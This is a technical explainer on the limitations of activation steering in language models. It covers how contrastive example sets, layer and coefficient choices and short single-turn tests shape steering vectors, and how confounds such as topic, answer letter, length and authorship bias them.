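# Limitations of activation steering: curated contrastive examples, manual tracing and short single-turn tests

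## What is activation steering, and which steps depend on human choices?

Activation steering is a technique for changing a language model's behaviour without changing its weights, the parameters it learned in training. While the model generates text, a researcher adds a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The vector corresponds to a behaviour, such as refusing requests or flattering the user. Adding it usually makes the behaviour more common, and subtracting it makes the behaviour less common.

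*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration with GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. The model continued the opening "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". After the researchers added a vector computed from the words "Love" and "Hate", it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

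Activation steering depends on people at three steps, and each dependence limits the technique. Researchers choose the example texts they use to compute the vector. They find where to add it by trial and error, or by tracing the model's computation by hand. They test the result mostly on short prompts with one reply each, and few human readers ever rate those replies.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

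A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2-XL) and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new values from the current lists and adds them to those lists. Part of this computation is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Because layers add to the lists instead of overwriting them, each token's list is a running sum, called the residual stream. Bau Lab's course notes credit this idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

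An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. A 32-layer model therefore produces 3,200 activations for a 100-token reply, not counting the prompt, and anyone steering the model has to choose which ones to change.

Two observations help explain why adding numbers in the middle of such a computation can produce something other than nonsense. First, *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that layers write features into small parts of the residual stream, where later layers read them, so a change to the stream at one layer can affect the layers above it. Second, many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts for which researchers have reported such directions. If refusal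 corresponds to a direction, moving an activation along it should make the model refuse more. How well this holds for any given behaviour has to be tested.

### The two formulas

Suppose a researcher wants more polite replies. She collects some polite texts and some rude ones, runs the model on all of them and records the activations at layer $l$. The steering vector is the average activation on the polite texts minus the average on the rude ones:

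$$v_l = \operatorname{mean}(h_l^{+}) - \operatorname{mean}(h_l^{-})$$

This is the difference of means. During generation she adds a multiple of it to the activations at that layer:

$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} + a \cdot v_l \quad \text{for each chosen token position } t$$

The number $a$ is the steering coefficient, and a negative value pushes the output towards rudeness. The layer and the token positions together are the injection site.

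Suppose a toy model has two numbers per token. Two polite texts give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2), and two rude texts give (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (3, 1). If a new prompt gives the activation (1, 2) at the same layer, adding the vector with a coefficient of 1 changes it to (4, 3), close to the polite texts. A coefficient of 4 changes it to (13, 6), which is far outside the range the later layers usually receive, and the generated text tends to become incoherent.

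The second number matters too. If the first tracks politeness and the second tracks length, then the polite texts happened to be longer, and the vector will lengthen replies as well as soften them. Length is here a confound, a feature other than the target that differs systematically between the two sets of examples. (In a real model no single number stands for politeness, so nobody can spot the problem by looking at the vector.)

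### Where the method came from

Earlier researchers had searched for steering vectors with gradient descent, an optimisation procedure they had to run again for every vector. Turner and colleagues' method, activation addition, instead computes a vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". It records the activations for both prompts at one layer, subtracts one set from the other, and adds the scaled difference to the activations near the start of the user's prompt. When they steered GPT-2-XL at the best layer with a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank, over 90% of its continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

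A couple of months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, set out a broader programme for both reading concepts from activations and controlling them. They place a set of texts, typically between 5 and 128, in a template that asks how much of a concept each text contains. They record the activations and fit a linear model to them, usually by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most. To control the model, they add this direction to its activations or subtract it. The analysis doesn't determine which end of the direction means more of the concept, so in their truthfulness experiments they used a few further examples to fix the sign and choose the layer. They caution that a direction that works for detecting a concept may not work for controlling it.

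Most later work builds on contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). It averages the difference in activations over hundreds of contrastive pairs, whereas the earlier method, activation addition, used one pair. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end. In one example, the question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like; "(A)" accepts the change and "(B)" refuses it. Because the two texts differ by one token, subtracting their activations should cancel most of what is unrelated to the behaviour, and averaging reduces the remaining noise. The researchers used between 290 and 1,000 pairs for each of seven behaviours.

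The method has barely changed since. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) derives a gratitude vector by applying the same subtraction to 506 pieces of human writing.

### Why people steer at all

The usual alternatives to steering are prompting and finetuning, which retrains the model's weights. Steering needs no retraining. Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, whereas finetuning the same 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Turner and colleagues point to an advantage that may be more useful than this modest saving. A machine that can run the model can also compute the vector, without the extra memory that training requires.

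Steering is also reversible. *Implementing activation steering*, a tutorial for beginners, uses one line of code to attach the addition to a layer and another to remove it. The coefficient can vary continuously, unlike the wording of a prompt. The vector can also be combined with a prompt. On questions that test whether Llama 2 13B accepts correction, the average probability of the accepting answer was 0.57 with neither a vector nor a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). A system prompt that asked the model to accept correction raised it to 0.79, and using the vector with that prompt raised it to 0.93.

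Activation steering requires reading and changing a model's activations. Users who reach a model only through a company's interface normally can't do this, so in practice steering is limited to people who have the weights. Turner and colleagues also doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill.

### Where a person decides

A person first writes or selects the examples, deciding what counts as the behaviour and what counts as its opposite. Small differences in the examples can affect whether steering works. On GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues' "Love" vector had no useful effect when they subtracted a blank prompt instead of "Hate". They report trying various pairs until their demonstrations worked, although they found several striking demonstrations within the first hour.

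Extracting the vector requires a researcher to choose which tokens to read, because each token in a text has its own activation. Panickssery and colleagues read the activation at the answer letter. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) uses the last token, on the grounds that attention has by then gathered information from everything before it. The gratitude study averages over all tokens. A careless choice can capture the wrong activation. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), a fixed position often landed on padding or on the marker that ends the text, and the researchers had to adjust it for each model architecture until it fell on the bracket after the answer letter.

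Researchers must next choose where in the model to add the vector. They usually run a layer sweep, trying the same intervention at many layers and keeping the one that scores best. Panickssery and colleagues swept every layer and found the strongest effect around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models that handle both images and text, swept with coefficients of +1 and −1 and settled on layer 21, or on layers 20 to 24 together. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) instead adds its vector at layer 40, partly because half the network then remains to act on the change. Some researchers trace the computation with attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of how much each layer and token position influences a chosen output. Researchers have to find good settings for each new model, but not necessarily for each behaviour, since all seven behaviours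 in the Llama 2 study peaked at similar layers, and Turner and colleagues report that good settings carry over between uses.

Researchers also choose the coefficient, which sets how strongly the vector is applied. When Turner and colleagues set it to +100 for the wedding vector, GPT-2-XL produced broken sentences about a wedding. No single scale works across models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user), tried magnitudes from 500 to 5,000 on a Gemma model and from 50 to 500 on a Qwen model, whose activations are smaller at the layer in question. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) is an example of careful tuning at present. It took two candidate layers from earlier work, tried coefficients from 1 to 5 at each, and kept the setting with the most of the desired trait among those whose coherence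 score (how fluent, structured and free of repetition the text is) averaged at least 75. It then refined the coefficient in steps of 0.1. The minimum of 75 is also a human judgement about how much damage to the text is acceptable.

Finally, someone decides what counts as success. Panickssery and colleagues tested each behaviour on 50 questions that they had not used to build the vector. For free-form answers, they used GPT-4 as an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies, and checked a sample of its ratings themselves. They also chose the layer using those same 50 questions, which can inflate the results, though the effect on the Llama 2 results is probably small because the same layer worked best for all seven behaviours. The sycophancy study avoids this problem by tuning on one half of its questions and testing mostly on the other. A larger gap is that each question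 gets a single reply, so the tests don't cover long conversations, where the model keeps using the stored keys and values (the KV cache) of earlier steered tokens.

### How the choices compound

These decisions interact, so a researcher can't get them right one at a time. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), vectors built from few examples work best at low coefficients, while vectors built from more examples keep improving at higher ones. Comparing two sets of examples at a single coefficient can therefore make the worse set look better. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their sweep, which compared all layers at the same multiplier although the best multiplier may differ between layers.

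A good vector can seem ineffective if it is added at the wrong layer. When Panickssery and colleagues took a vector from layer 13 and added it at other layers, it still worked at many of them, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17, so anyone who tested only late layers would have rejected the vector. *ORBIT* (2026) reports an even wider spread for contrastive activation addition on Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers steered for humour and sycophancy at once. The score was 0.7 at layers 4 and 28 and 6.1 at layer 16. But coherence fell to 50 at layer 16, so choosing a layer by its effect on behaviour alone would have badly degraded the text.

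Tests of steering are short partly because people have to try so many settings. The coarse search in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors* used five questions per setting, which makes 50 replies for two layers and five coefficients. The same search over 32 layers would take 800 replies, and with 100 questions per setting it would take 16,000, for one vector in one model. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes the usual search for a good strength as exhaustive and computationally demanding.

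A short test can make a steering vector seem more effective than it is. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) built vectors for Llama 3 models from multiple-choice questions. The vectors worked on held-out questions of the same kind, within a limited range of strengths. The researchers then created 540 synthetic questions closer to what users might ask, some offering two options and others open-ended. They had Llama 3 70B, the larger of the two models they steered, rate the replies for behaviour and coherence. The vectors made no obvious difference on these questions, and the test doesn't show why. The cause could be poor examples or a layer that suits only multiple-choice answers, but the published curves for these questions vary the strength and not the layer.

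## Why does a steering vector inherit the faults of its examples?

A steering vector computed as a difference of means includes every average difference between the positive and negative examples, so it includes confounds as well as the intended difference. Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't remove the confounds.

### The algebra of a confound

Suppose that the activation for a text is a sum of a part common to all texts, a part for the concept, a part for the topic, and noise:

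$$h = b + z_c\,c + z_u\,u + \varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is the common part, $c$ is the direction for the concept and $u$ is the direction for the topic. The number $z_c$ is 1 if the text shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and $z_u$ does the same for the topic. Every positive example shows the concept and no negative example does. Let $p^{+}$ be the share of positive examples on the topic and $p^{-}$ the share of negative ones. Averaging each set and subtracting gives, apart from noise,

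$$v = c + (p^{+} - p^{-})\,u$$

The common part cancels because both averages contain it. The topic cancels only if it is equally frequent on both sides.

In a simple example, a concept direction has length 1 and a topic direction at right angles to it has length 2. If 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones are on the topic, the steering vector has a concept component of 1 and a topic component of (0.8 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.2. Its length is √(1 + 1.44) ≈ 1.56. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The steering vector's cosine similarity is 1/1.56 = 0.64 with the concept and 1.2/1.56 = 0.77 with the topic. The vector was meant to capture the concept, but it points more towards the topic. A larger steering coefficient multiplies both components and leaves their ratio unchanged.

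With ten examples on each side, the shares might by chance be 70% and 30%. With ten thousand, they would be very close to 80% and 20%, and the vector would be very close to (1, 1.2). A larger sample reduces the noise, but it only estimates the same wrong direction more precisely.

Changing the mixture does help. If half of each set is on the topic, the vector is (1, 0). Pairing also cancels any feature that both texts in a pair share, such as the question in Panickssery and colleagues' pairs. *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024) relies on this when it subtracts the activations for unbiased prompts from those for stereotyped ones, assuming that this will "effectively remove contextual noise" and keep only the bias. The assumption holds if the two kinds of prompt differ, on average, only in the stereotype, and somebody has to check that they do.

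### Mean-centring, an earlier remedy

In real models the common part $b$ is large. For example, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, *understanding counterbalancing subtractions*, averaged GPT-2-XL's activations at a middle layer over stories of one genre, then looked up which words in the model's vocabulary best matched the average. The genre had almost no visible influence, since the top words were "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive" for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories alike.

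Mean-centring, a remedy from 2023, subtracts the average activation over a broad sample of text. It is useful when a concept has plenty of examples but no natural opposite to use as the negative set. After centring, the fantasy vector matched "Elven" and "warrior", and the science fiction vector matched "cosmic" and "interstellar". The sports vector was less convincing, since its top matches included "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding", which are more typical of dramatic stories than of sport.

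The post explains this by decomposing the average over sports stories into sports + stories + centre. Subtracting the centre leaves sports + stories, because all the examples were stories and most general text isn't. Subtracting the average over stories of many genres, which is stories + centre, leaves only sports. After this second subtraction, the top words became "applause", "clinch" and "cheering". The author had run no systematic experiment and calls the evidence anecdotal, but the reasoning agrees with the algebra above. Centring removes only what the examples share with all text. To remove a feature they share with each other by accident, the researcher needs a reference set that also has that feature.

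The content of the negative examples also affects the vector. "Love" minus "Hate" adds love and subtracts hate, which are separate changes unless love and hate are opposite ends of one direction. If a researcher uses sports stories as the negative examples for fantasy, the vector will also steer away from sport.

### An experiment with a planted topic

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately created a topic confound and measured the harm it caused. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark whose concepts include fishing terms and references to islands. They sorted the instructions into five topic groups by clustering their activations, and built two training sets of equal size. The balanced set kept the natural proportions of the topics, while the skewed set took about 90% of its examples from a single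 topic.

An LLM judge rated the steered replies from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The AxBench score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a reply that mentions fishing in broken sentences can't score well.

They first tested a vector equal to the mean activation for the concept minus the mean over all concepts. Its score fell 46%, from 0.565 with the balanced set to 0.306 with the skewed set. With the skewed set, its cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849, so about 72% (0.849²) of its squared length lay along the topic, compared with 59% in the worked example above.

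Next they used the true topic labels to delete the topic from the vector. With $u$ scaled to length 1, this "oracle" correction is

$$v' = v - u\,(u^{\top} v)$$

The score rose back to 0.583. The training examples were still the same skewed ones, so the topic component must account for nearly all of the loss. The oracle did slightly better than the vector from the balanced set. With ten concepts this could easily be chance, though it could also mean that the natural mix of topics contained a mild confound.

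A 90% skew is severe, and ordinary datasets probably lose less than 46%. The experiment is still the most direct evidence here, because the researchers knew what the confound was and could remove it.

### Removing the confound by projection

The oracle is of little practical use, because a researcher who already knew which confound to label could balance the dataset instead. Xenos and colleagues therefore propose contrastive covariance steering, which requires examples of other concepts instead of topic labels. It suppresses the directions along which those concepts also vary.

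The method averages the activations for each concept, then averages those means to get the grand mean $\mu_G$. The displacement of the target concept $t$ is its mean minus the grand mean, $\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$. Averaging over many concepts dilutes the peculiarities that a single negative set would pass on to the vector in full.

The second step computes a scatter matrix for every concept $c$:

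$$S_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i}(h_{c,i}-\mu_G)(h_{c,i}-\mu_G)^{\top}$$

This matrix records how far the concept's $n_c$ activations lie from the grand mean in each direction. It counts both the variation among the concept's own examples and the distance of their average from the grand mean. The method then subtracts the average scatter of the other concepts, $\bar S$, from the scatter of the target:

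$$A_t = S_t - r\,\bar S$$

The weight $r$ sets how heavily variation in the other concepts counts against a direction. The leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ are the directions, at right angles to each other, along which the target spreads most after this penalty. The method keeps $k$ of them as the columns of a matrix $W_t$. Finally, it projects the displacement onto them, which discards everything that lies outside:

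$$v_t = W_t W_t^{\top}\delta_t$$

The earlier toy example shows what the projection can do. Suppose there are many other concepts, that 20% of their texts are on the topic, and that they don't vary along the target concept's direction at all. The displacement is again (1, 1.2), and the two matrices are

$$S_t=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1.2\\ 1.2 & 2.08\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar S=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

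In this example the result depends heavily on the weight $r$. With $r = 10$, the bottom-right entry of $A_t$ is 2.08 − 6.4 = −4.32. The leading eigenvector has a cosine of 0.98 with the concept, and so does the steering vector if the method keeps only that direction. With $r = 1$, the entry is 1.44 and the leading eigenvector is (1, 1.2), so the projection changes nothing.

On the skewed AxBench data, the projected vector scored 0.543, 12% below its score with the balanced set. Its cosine with the topic direction was 0.071. It closed about 86% of the gap between the uncorrected vector and the oracle without topic labels.

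Outside the planted experiment, the method also beat all six rival steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models (8 or 9 billion parameters) and four benchmarks, although the margin was sometimes tiny (83.1 against 82.9 for personality traits on Llama 3.1 8B). The researchers then removed parts of the method in turn and found that both parts matter. On AxBench, projection added 0.28 to 0.36 points to the plain difference of means and 0.17 to 0.19 points to the grand-mean version, and the full method scored highest on every model.

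The confound is visible in the example of date-related programming terms on Qwen3-8B. The words that best matched the plain difference of means were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". After projection, the best matches were fragments of date-handling code, such as "=datetime" and ".strftime".

The comparison probably makes projection look somewhat better than it is. AxBench uses the same concept-free texts as negatives for every concept, so a plain difference of means also contains any topic or format typical of the concept's examples. This makes AxBench a hard test for that method. Projection's gains of 75% to 151% over it may not carry over to closely matched pairs, where the subtraction already cancels more of the shared topic and format. A simple instruction in the prompt also scored higher on AxBench than any steering method, at 0.97 to 1.05 against 0.78 to 0.84 for the projected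 vectors on Llama and Gemma.

For projection, the researchers tuned $k$ and $r$ for each concept by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts, and the chosen weights ranged from 0 to 300. A fixed setting of $k = 32$ and $r = 1$ still beat every competing method in 10 of the 12 combinations, but it lowered the AxBench score by 0.14 to 0.19 points. Projection also requires labelled examples of other concepts. Using 5 to 10 other concepts gave most of the benefit. The score was 0.811 with 10 and 0.814 with 20, and it declined with 50.

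Each concept also needs enough examples. For a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, a scatter matrix has more than 8 million distinct entries, but 100 examples can show variation along at most 100 directions. Xenos and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when data are very scarce.

If every positive example is on the topic and no example of any other concept is, the method treats the topic as part of the concept. This happens because the other concepts have no scatter along the topic, so no value of $r$ penalises it. Nothing in such data could separate the two. The planted experiment was easier in this respect because the topic came from a pool of instructions that the concepts shared.

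### Answer letters, labels, length and authorship

Topic is an easy confound to think of, and a researcher can notice it by reading the examples, but other confounds are part of the format. Multiple-choice pairs differ in the answer letter, so a vector can encode a preference for "A" over "B". *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) examined datasets where steering pushed many answers the wrong way, and found that models were easier to steer when the answer showing the target behaviour had a particular letter. This was B in a dataset about accepting correction and A in one about self-awareness. The effect concerns how far the vector moves the answer, so it is distinct from a model's ordinary tendency to favour one letter. It explains some, but not all, of the variation between questions.

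A steering vector can also inherit an imbalance in its examples' class labels. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). One way to try to improve the model is to steer it with the average activation for its successes minus the average for its failures. If the failures are mostly contradictions, the successes are mostly entailments, so the vector is approximately the entailment average minus the contradiction average. It then pushes the model towards one label regardless of the sentences' content. Deriving the vector with principal component analysis didn't solve the problem, and accuracy on entailment fell to 44.2%.

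The same paper lists three corrections that its tests could evaluate. A researcher can balance the successes and failures within each class, remove the part of the vector that directly raises the output scores of the labels, or swap the labels in the template so that they no longer go with the reasoning. She has to notice the label problem before she can make any of these corrections.

Sometimes the confound improves the score, so researchers have little reason to look for it. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions that can't be answered from the information given, so the right answer is "unknown". *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) shows that the bias score on these questions depends on how often the model gives an answer other than "unknown". Halving that rate halves the score, even if the remaining answers are as stereotyped as before. A vector that mostly teaches the model to decline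 can therefore appear to remove prejudice. To catch this, the researchers also checked how often steered models chose "unknown" when the question did contain the answer.

Length is harder to judge, because some behaviours take more words. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steers Gemma 2 9B towards using analogies. On creative writing prompts that didn't call for analogies, the vector added them and the text stayed fluent, but the average reply grew from 49 to 57 tokens. The extra length could come from the analogies themselves or from longer positive examples. Random vectors of the same size left the study's main score at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. The gain therefore wasn't something any disturbance of the activations would produce, but this comparison can't rule out a confound, since a random vector contains neither the concept nor the confound.

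A sharper test is to remove the suspected confound from the model and check whether steering still works. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) ran this test on vectors that change how risk-seeking a model says it is. The researchers suspected that twelve "shortcut" directions reflected general habits of answering, and deleted them from the activations. Almost none of the steering effect remained (the median share was −0.11), whereas deleting the same number of random directions preserved 0.99 of it. This could mean that the vectors relied on those habits. But the deletion also changed the model's answers without steering, so, as the researchers point out, it may simply have damaged the model's ability to answer such questions.

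Authorship can also be a confound. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes prompts with reference answers from a dataset or another model, and has the model under study answer the same prompts. It averages the activations for each set of answers and subtracts the model's average from the reference average. The resulting steering vector points from the model's own way of writing to that of the reference answers. The paper uses this vector deliberately, to make the reference answers look less foreign to the model during training. In ordinary steering, the same difference enters the vector by accident whenever people write the positive examples and the model writes the negative ones, or the reverse.

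Having the same model write both sides of each contrastive pair avoids differences in authorship and topic. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the target model answers each prompt twice, once under a system prompt for aligned behaviour and once under a malicious one. The answers may still differ in length and tone, because a model with malicious instructions may write more, or more dramatically, than one instructed to behave well.

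However, some inherited features do no harm. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven prompt formats. The format changed the vectors' directions, but they performed about equally well and tended to succeed on the same datasets. All 36 datasets offered a choice between two answers, so a format component that is harmless there may matter in other tasks. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* took vectors from positive and negative examples of a writing style and used them on summaries and emails, where their effect could weaken. This would be expected if the vectors contained features of the original examples, but a style may also be harder to express in an email.

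### Are good pairs easy to write?

In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) defend the use of contrastive pairs. Their method, AUSteer, changes at most 100 individual numbers in the activations instead of whole vectors. To choose them, it counts how often each number is higher for the positive text of a pair than for the negative one, and gives priority to numbers that differ in the same direction in nearly every pair.

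They argue that almost all steering methods need such pairs, not just theirs, and that the pairs are simple to construct from existing datasets. For new tasks, they offer a general recipe in which the positive text is a question with its correct answer, and the negative text is the same question with the most similar incorrect answer available, chosen by a sentence encoder (a model that compares meanings). On Llama 2 7B, this recipe gave an average accuracy of 61.53% over five reasoning and maths tasks, compared with 61.34% for their original pairs and 56.01% without steering.

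The first argument is correct, but it only shows that the comparison between methods is fair. If every method depends on pairs, a fault in the pairs affects all of them.

The second argument is convincing for tasks such as maths problems, where the recipe fits best. Both texts contain the same question and differ only in the answer, which leaves little room for unintended differences in topic or style. Behaviours such as flattery or politeness have no single correct answer to swap out, so the two texts have to differ in wording, and a person or a model has to write that wording.

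The positive and negative examples in the detoxification data are poorly matched. The negative examples are highly toxic prompts and the positive examples are safe responses, so the two sets differ in whether they are prompts or replies as well as in toxicity. Counting consistent differences does not separate the two. Similarly, if the positive text is longer in 80% of pairs, a number that tracks length will be higher for the positive text in about 80% of pairs, and may well rank above a number that tracks toxicity less reliably.

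The test of the general recipe partly answers this objection. The detoxification score was 89.99 with the new pairs and 89.24 with the original ones, so any faults in the original pairs did little damage to that score. But the score measures only toxicity, so it would not detect a change in length or register, and two recipes with the same confound could produce the same score. Feng and colleagues concede that reliance on contrastive pairs is an "inherent limitation" of existing steering methods.

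*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) shows the work involved in making clean pairs. It uses about 50 pairs per behaviour, each with the same prompt in the same template, and with the behaviour expressed in one member and suppressed in the other. The researchers then screen the prompt sets before the main experiment. To pass, steering must change the intended behaviour according to a judge that doesn't know which replies were steered, and this effect must be more than 1.5 times the largest effect on any other behaviour. This still allows quite a lot of contamination, since a vector can pass while changing another behaviour by almost two-thirds as much as the intended one. The screen also can't detect side effects on behaviours the researchers didn't choose to measure.

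*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) tries to do without such a list. It splits steering vectors into component vectors and has an LLM judge name the most prominent concept that each one adds to a reply. It also takes the difference between the embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) of the replies with and without steering. If a component shifts the meaning in a similar direction for many instructions, the researchers count it as purer. This can expose a component that mixes several ideas, but it doesn't show whether a component adds the intended idea, because one that inserted the same irrelevant topic into every reply would also look pure.

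## How many examples are needed, and can one tell beforehand whether they will work?

More examples make a steering vector more stable, but a stable vector can still fail. On the multiple-choice questions that researchers use most, vectors change little after roughly 100 to 150 contrastive pairs, and for a simple instruction 10 or 20 may be enough. Two measurements of the pairs can help predict failure before anyone steers the model. However, the evidence for them comes from multiple-choice tests on a single model, and a study of open-ended replies found that a cruder measurement did not predict whether steering would work.

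### Noise shrinks with more pairs, and bias doesn't

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the number of contrast examples among the main differences between steering methods. To see what extra pairs achieve, write the difference between the two activations in pair $i$ as

$$\Delta_i = s + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $s$ is the true direction of the behaviour. The bias $b$ is an error that all the pairs share on average, such as the topic component in the previous section. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ varies randomly from pair to pair. Averaging over many pairs shrinks the noise towards zero and leaves $s + b$.

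Suppose that each activation has 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 2 7B, that $s$ has length 1, and that there is no bias. Let the noise in each of the 4,096 numbers have a standard deviation of 0.1. That looks small, but together these errors have a length of 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4, so the difference from a single pair is mostly noise. Averaging $n$ pairs divides the length of the noise by √n. In so many dimensions random noise is almost at right angles to $s$, which gives

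$$\cos(v, s) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 40.96/n}}$$

Increasing the number of pairs from 16 to 256 reduces the noise's length from 1.6 to 0.4 and raises the vector's cosine with the true direction from about 0.53 to 0.93.

The topic confound from the previous section has length 1.2 and is at right angles to the behaviour, so including it adds 1.2² = 1.44 under the square root, whatever the number of pairs.

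| Pairs | Length of the noise | Cosine without the confound | Cosine with the confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 256 | 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

With few pairs the confound hardly matters, because noise swamps everything. With 256 pairs it accounts for nearly all of the remaining error.

A researcher doesn't know the true direction, so she can't compute these cosines, but she can build two vectors from separate sets of pairs and compute the cosine between them. In this example, two vectors from 256 pairs each would have a cosine of 0.86 without the confound and 0.94 with it, because both vectors would contain the confound. This comparison therefore detects noise but not bias, and a biased dataset can score higher than a clean one.

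In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) computed steering vectors by taking the activations for a request with an added instruction and subtracting those for the same request without it. When the instruction was to leave out a certain word, the vector made the word more likely, presumably because every such instruction mentions the word. More pairs would have produced a cleaner vector for the forbidden word without removing this bias. The researchers instead built a vector for including the word and subtracted it, which worked.

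### How many pairs are enough in practice?

Braun measured how quickly steering vectors converge as more pairs are used. For each of 36 multiple-choice datasets, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs on Llama 2 7B Chat and compared it with vectors computed from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. The cosine similarity to the reference exceeded 0.9 for most datasets with 100 pairs, and 0.95 for most with 150. These figures slightly overstate the convergence because the subsets were drawn from the same 500 pairs as the reference.

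The noise formula agrees well with this. Let $r$ be the length of a typical single-pair difference divided by the length of the averaged vector. If the pairs all have similar lengths, the term 40.96/n becomes (r² − 1)/n. In Braun's data, $r$ is near 2 for the behaviours that are easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest. The averaged vector needs about 28 pairs to reach a cosine of 0.95 with the average over unlimited pairs when $r$ is 2, and about 139 when $r$ is 4. The worked example has a ratio of 6.5, so its pairs are noisier than most real ones. Behaviours that are hard to steer therefore also need more pairs, but extra pairs only improve the estimate of the average, which may still be biased.

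Stolfo and colleagues used far fewer examples for their word vectors and found that 20 were enough to make Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B include a requested word more often. They used 50 base requests for reply length and about 450 examples per instruction, including those for validation, for output formats such as JSON. They say that they did not extensively investigate how the number of examples affects the vectors. Twenty examples worked for one kind of instruction, but nobody has shown that 20 would be enough for sycophancy or risk-taking.

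So few examples were probably enough because of the instruction itself. All the positive prompts ask for the same thing in similar words, so their differences from the plain prompts point in similar directions. Braun's results show the same pattern. With prompt formats that put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before the question and no answer letter after it, ten pairs gave a cosine above 0.95 for most datasets. But these vectors steered no better than those from other formats, so fast convergence can simply reflect text that the examples share.

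Examples can also be less varied than their number suggests. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from using double spaces to imitating Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it or ask for something neutral, and combined each with 20 questions. This gives 200 examples but only five wordings on each side. Any effect that a prompt's peculiar wording has on the activations is therefore averaged over only five wordings, and adding more questions doesn't reduce it.

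### More examples allow stronger steering

Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples and tried steering coefficients from 1 to 10. Both the best coefficient and the coefficient at which text quality collapsed rose with the number of examples. They conclude that 10 examples are enough to find the direction, and that 100 or more reduce the noise enough for stronger steering. They plot this result for only one of the 50 behaviours, a vegan persona, so the numbers may differ for the others.

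Noise could explain this, because the coefficient multiplies the noise in a vector along with the signal. In the worked example, the noise has length 2.0 with 10 pairs and 0.64 with 100. If the text breaks down at a certain amount of added noise, 100 pairs allow a coefficient about three times as high as 10 pairs do. The real gain is probably smaller, because too much of the behaviour's own direction also damages the text.

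The same arithmetic explains why steering improved as Bas and Novak added examples, even though the raw difference between the positive and negative activations shrank, a result they found counterintuitive. In the worked example (without the confound), the vector's length falls from 2.3 with 10 pairs to 1.2 with 100, because noise adds length. A long vector can therefore indicate too few examples, and choosing pairs for the largest difference may select noisy ones.

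### One vector can push different questions in opposite directions

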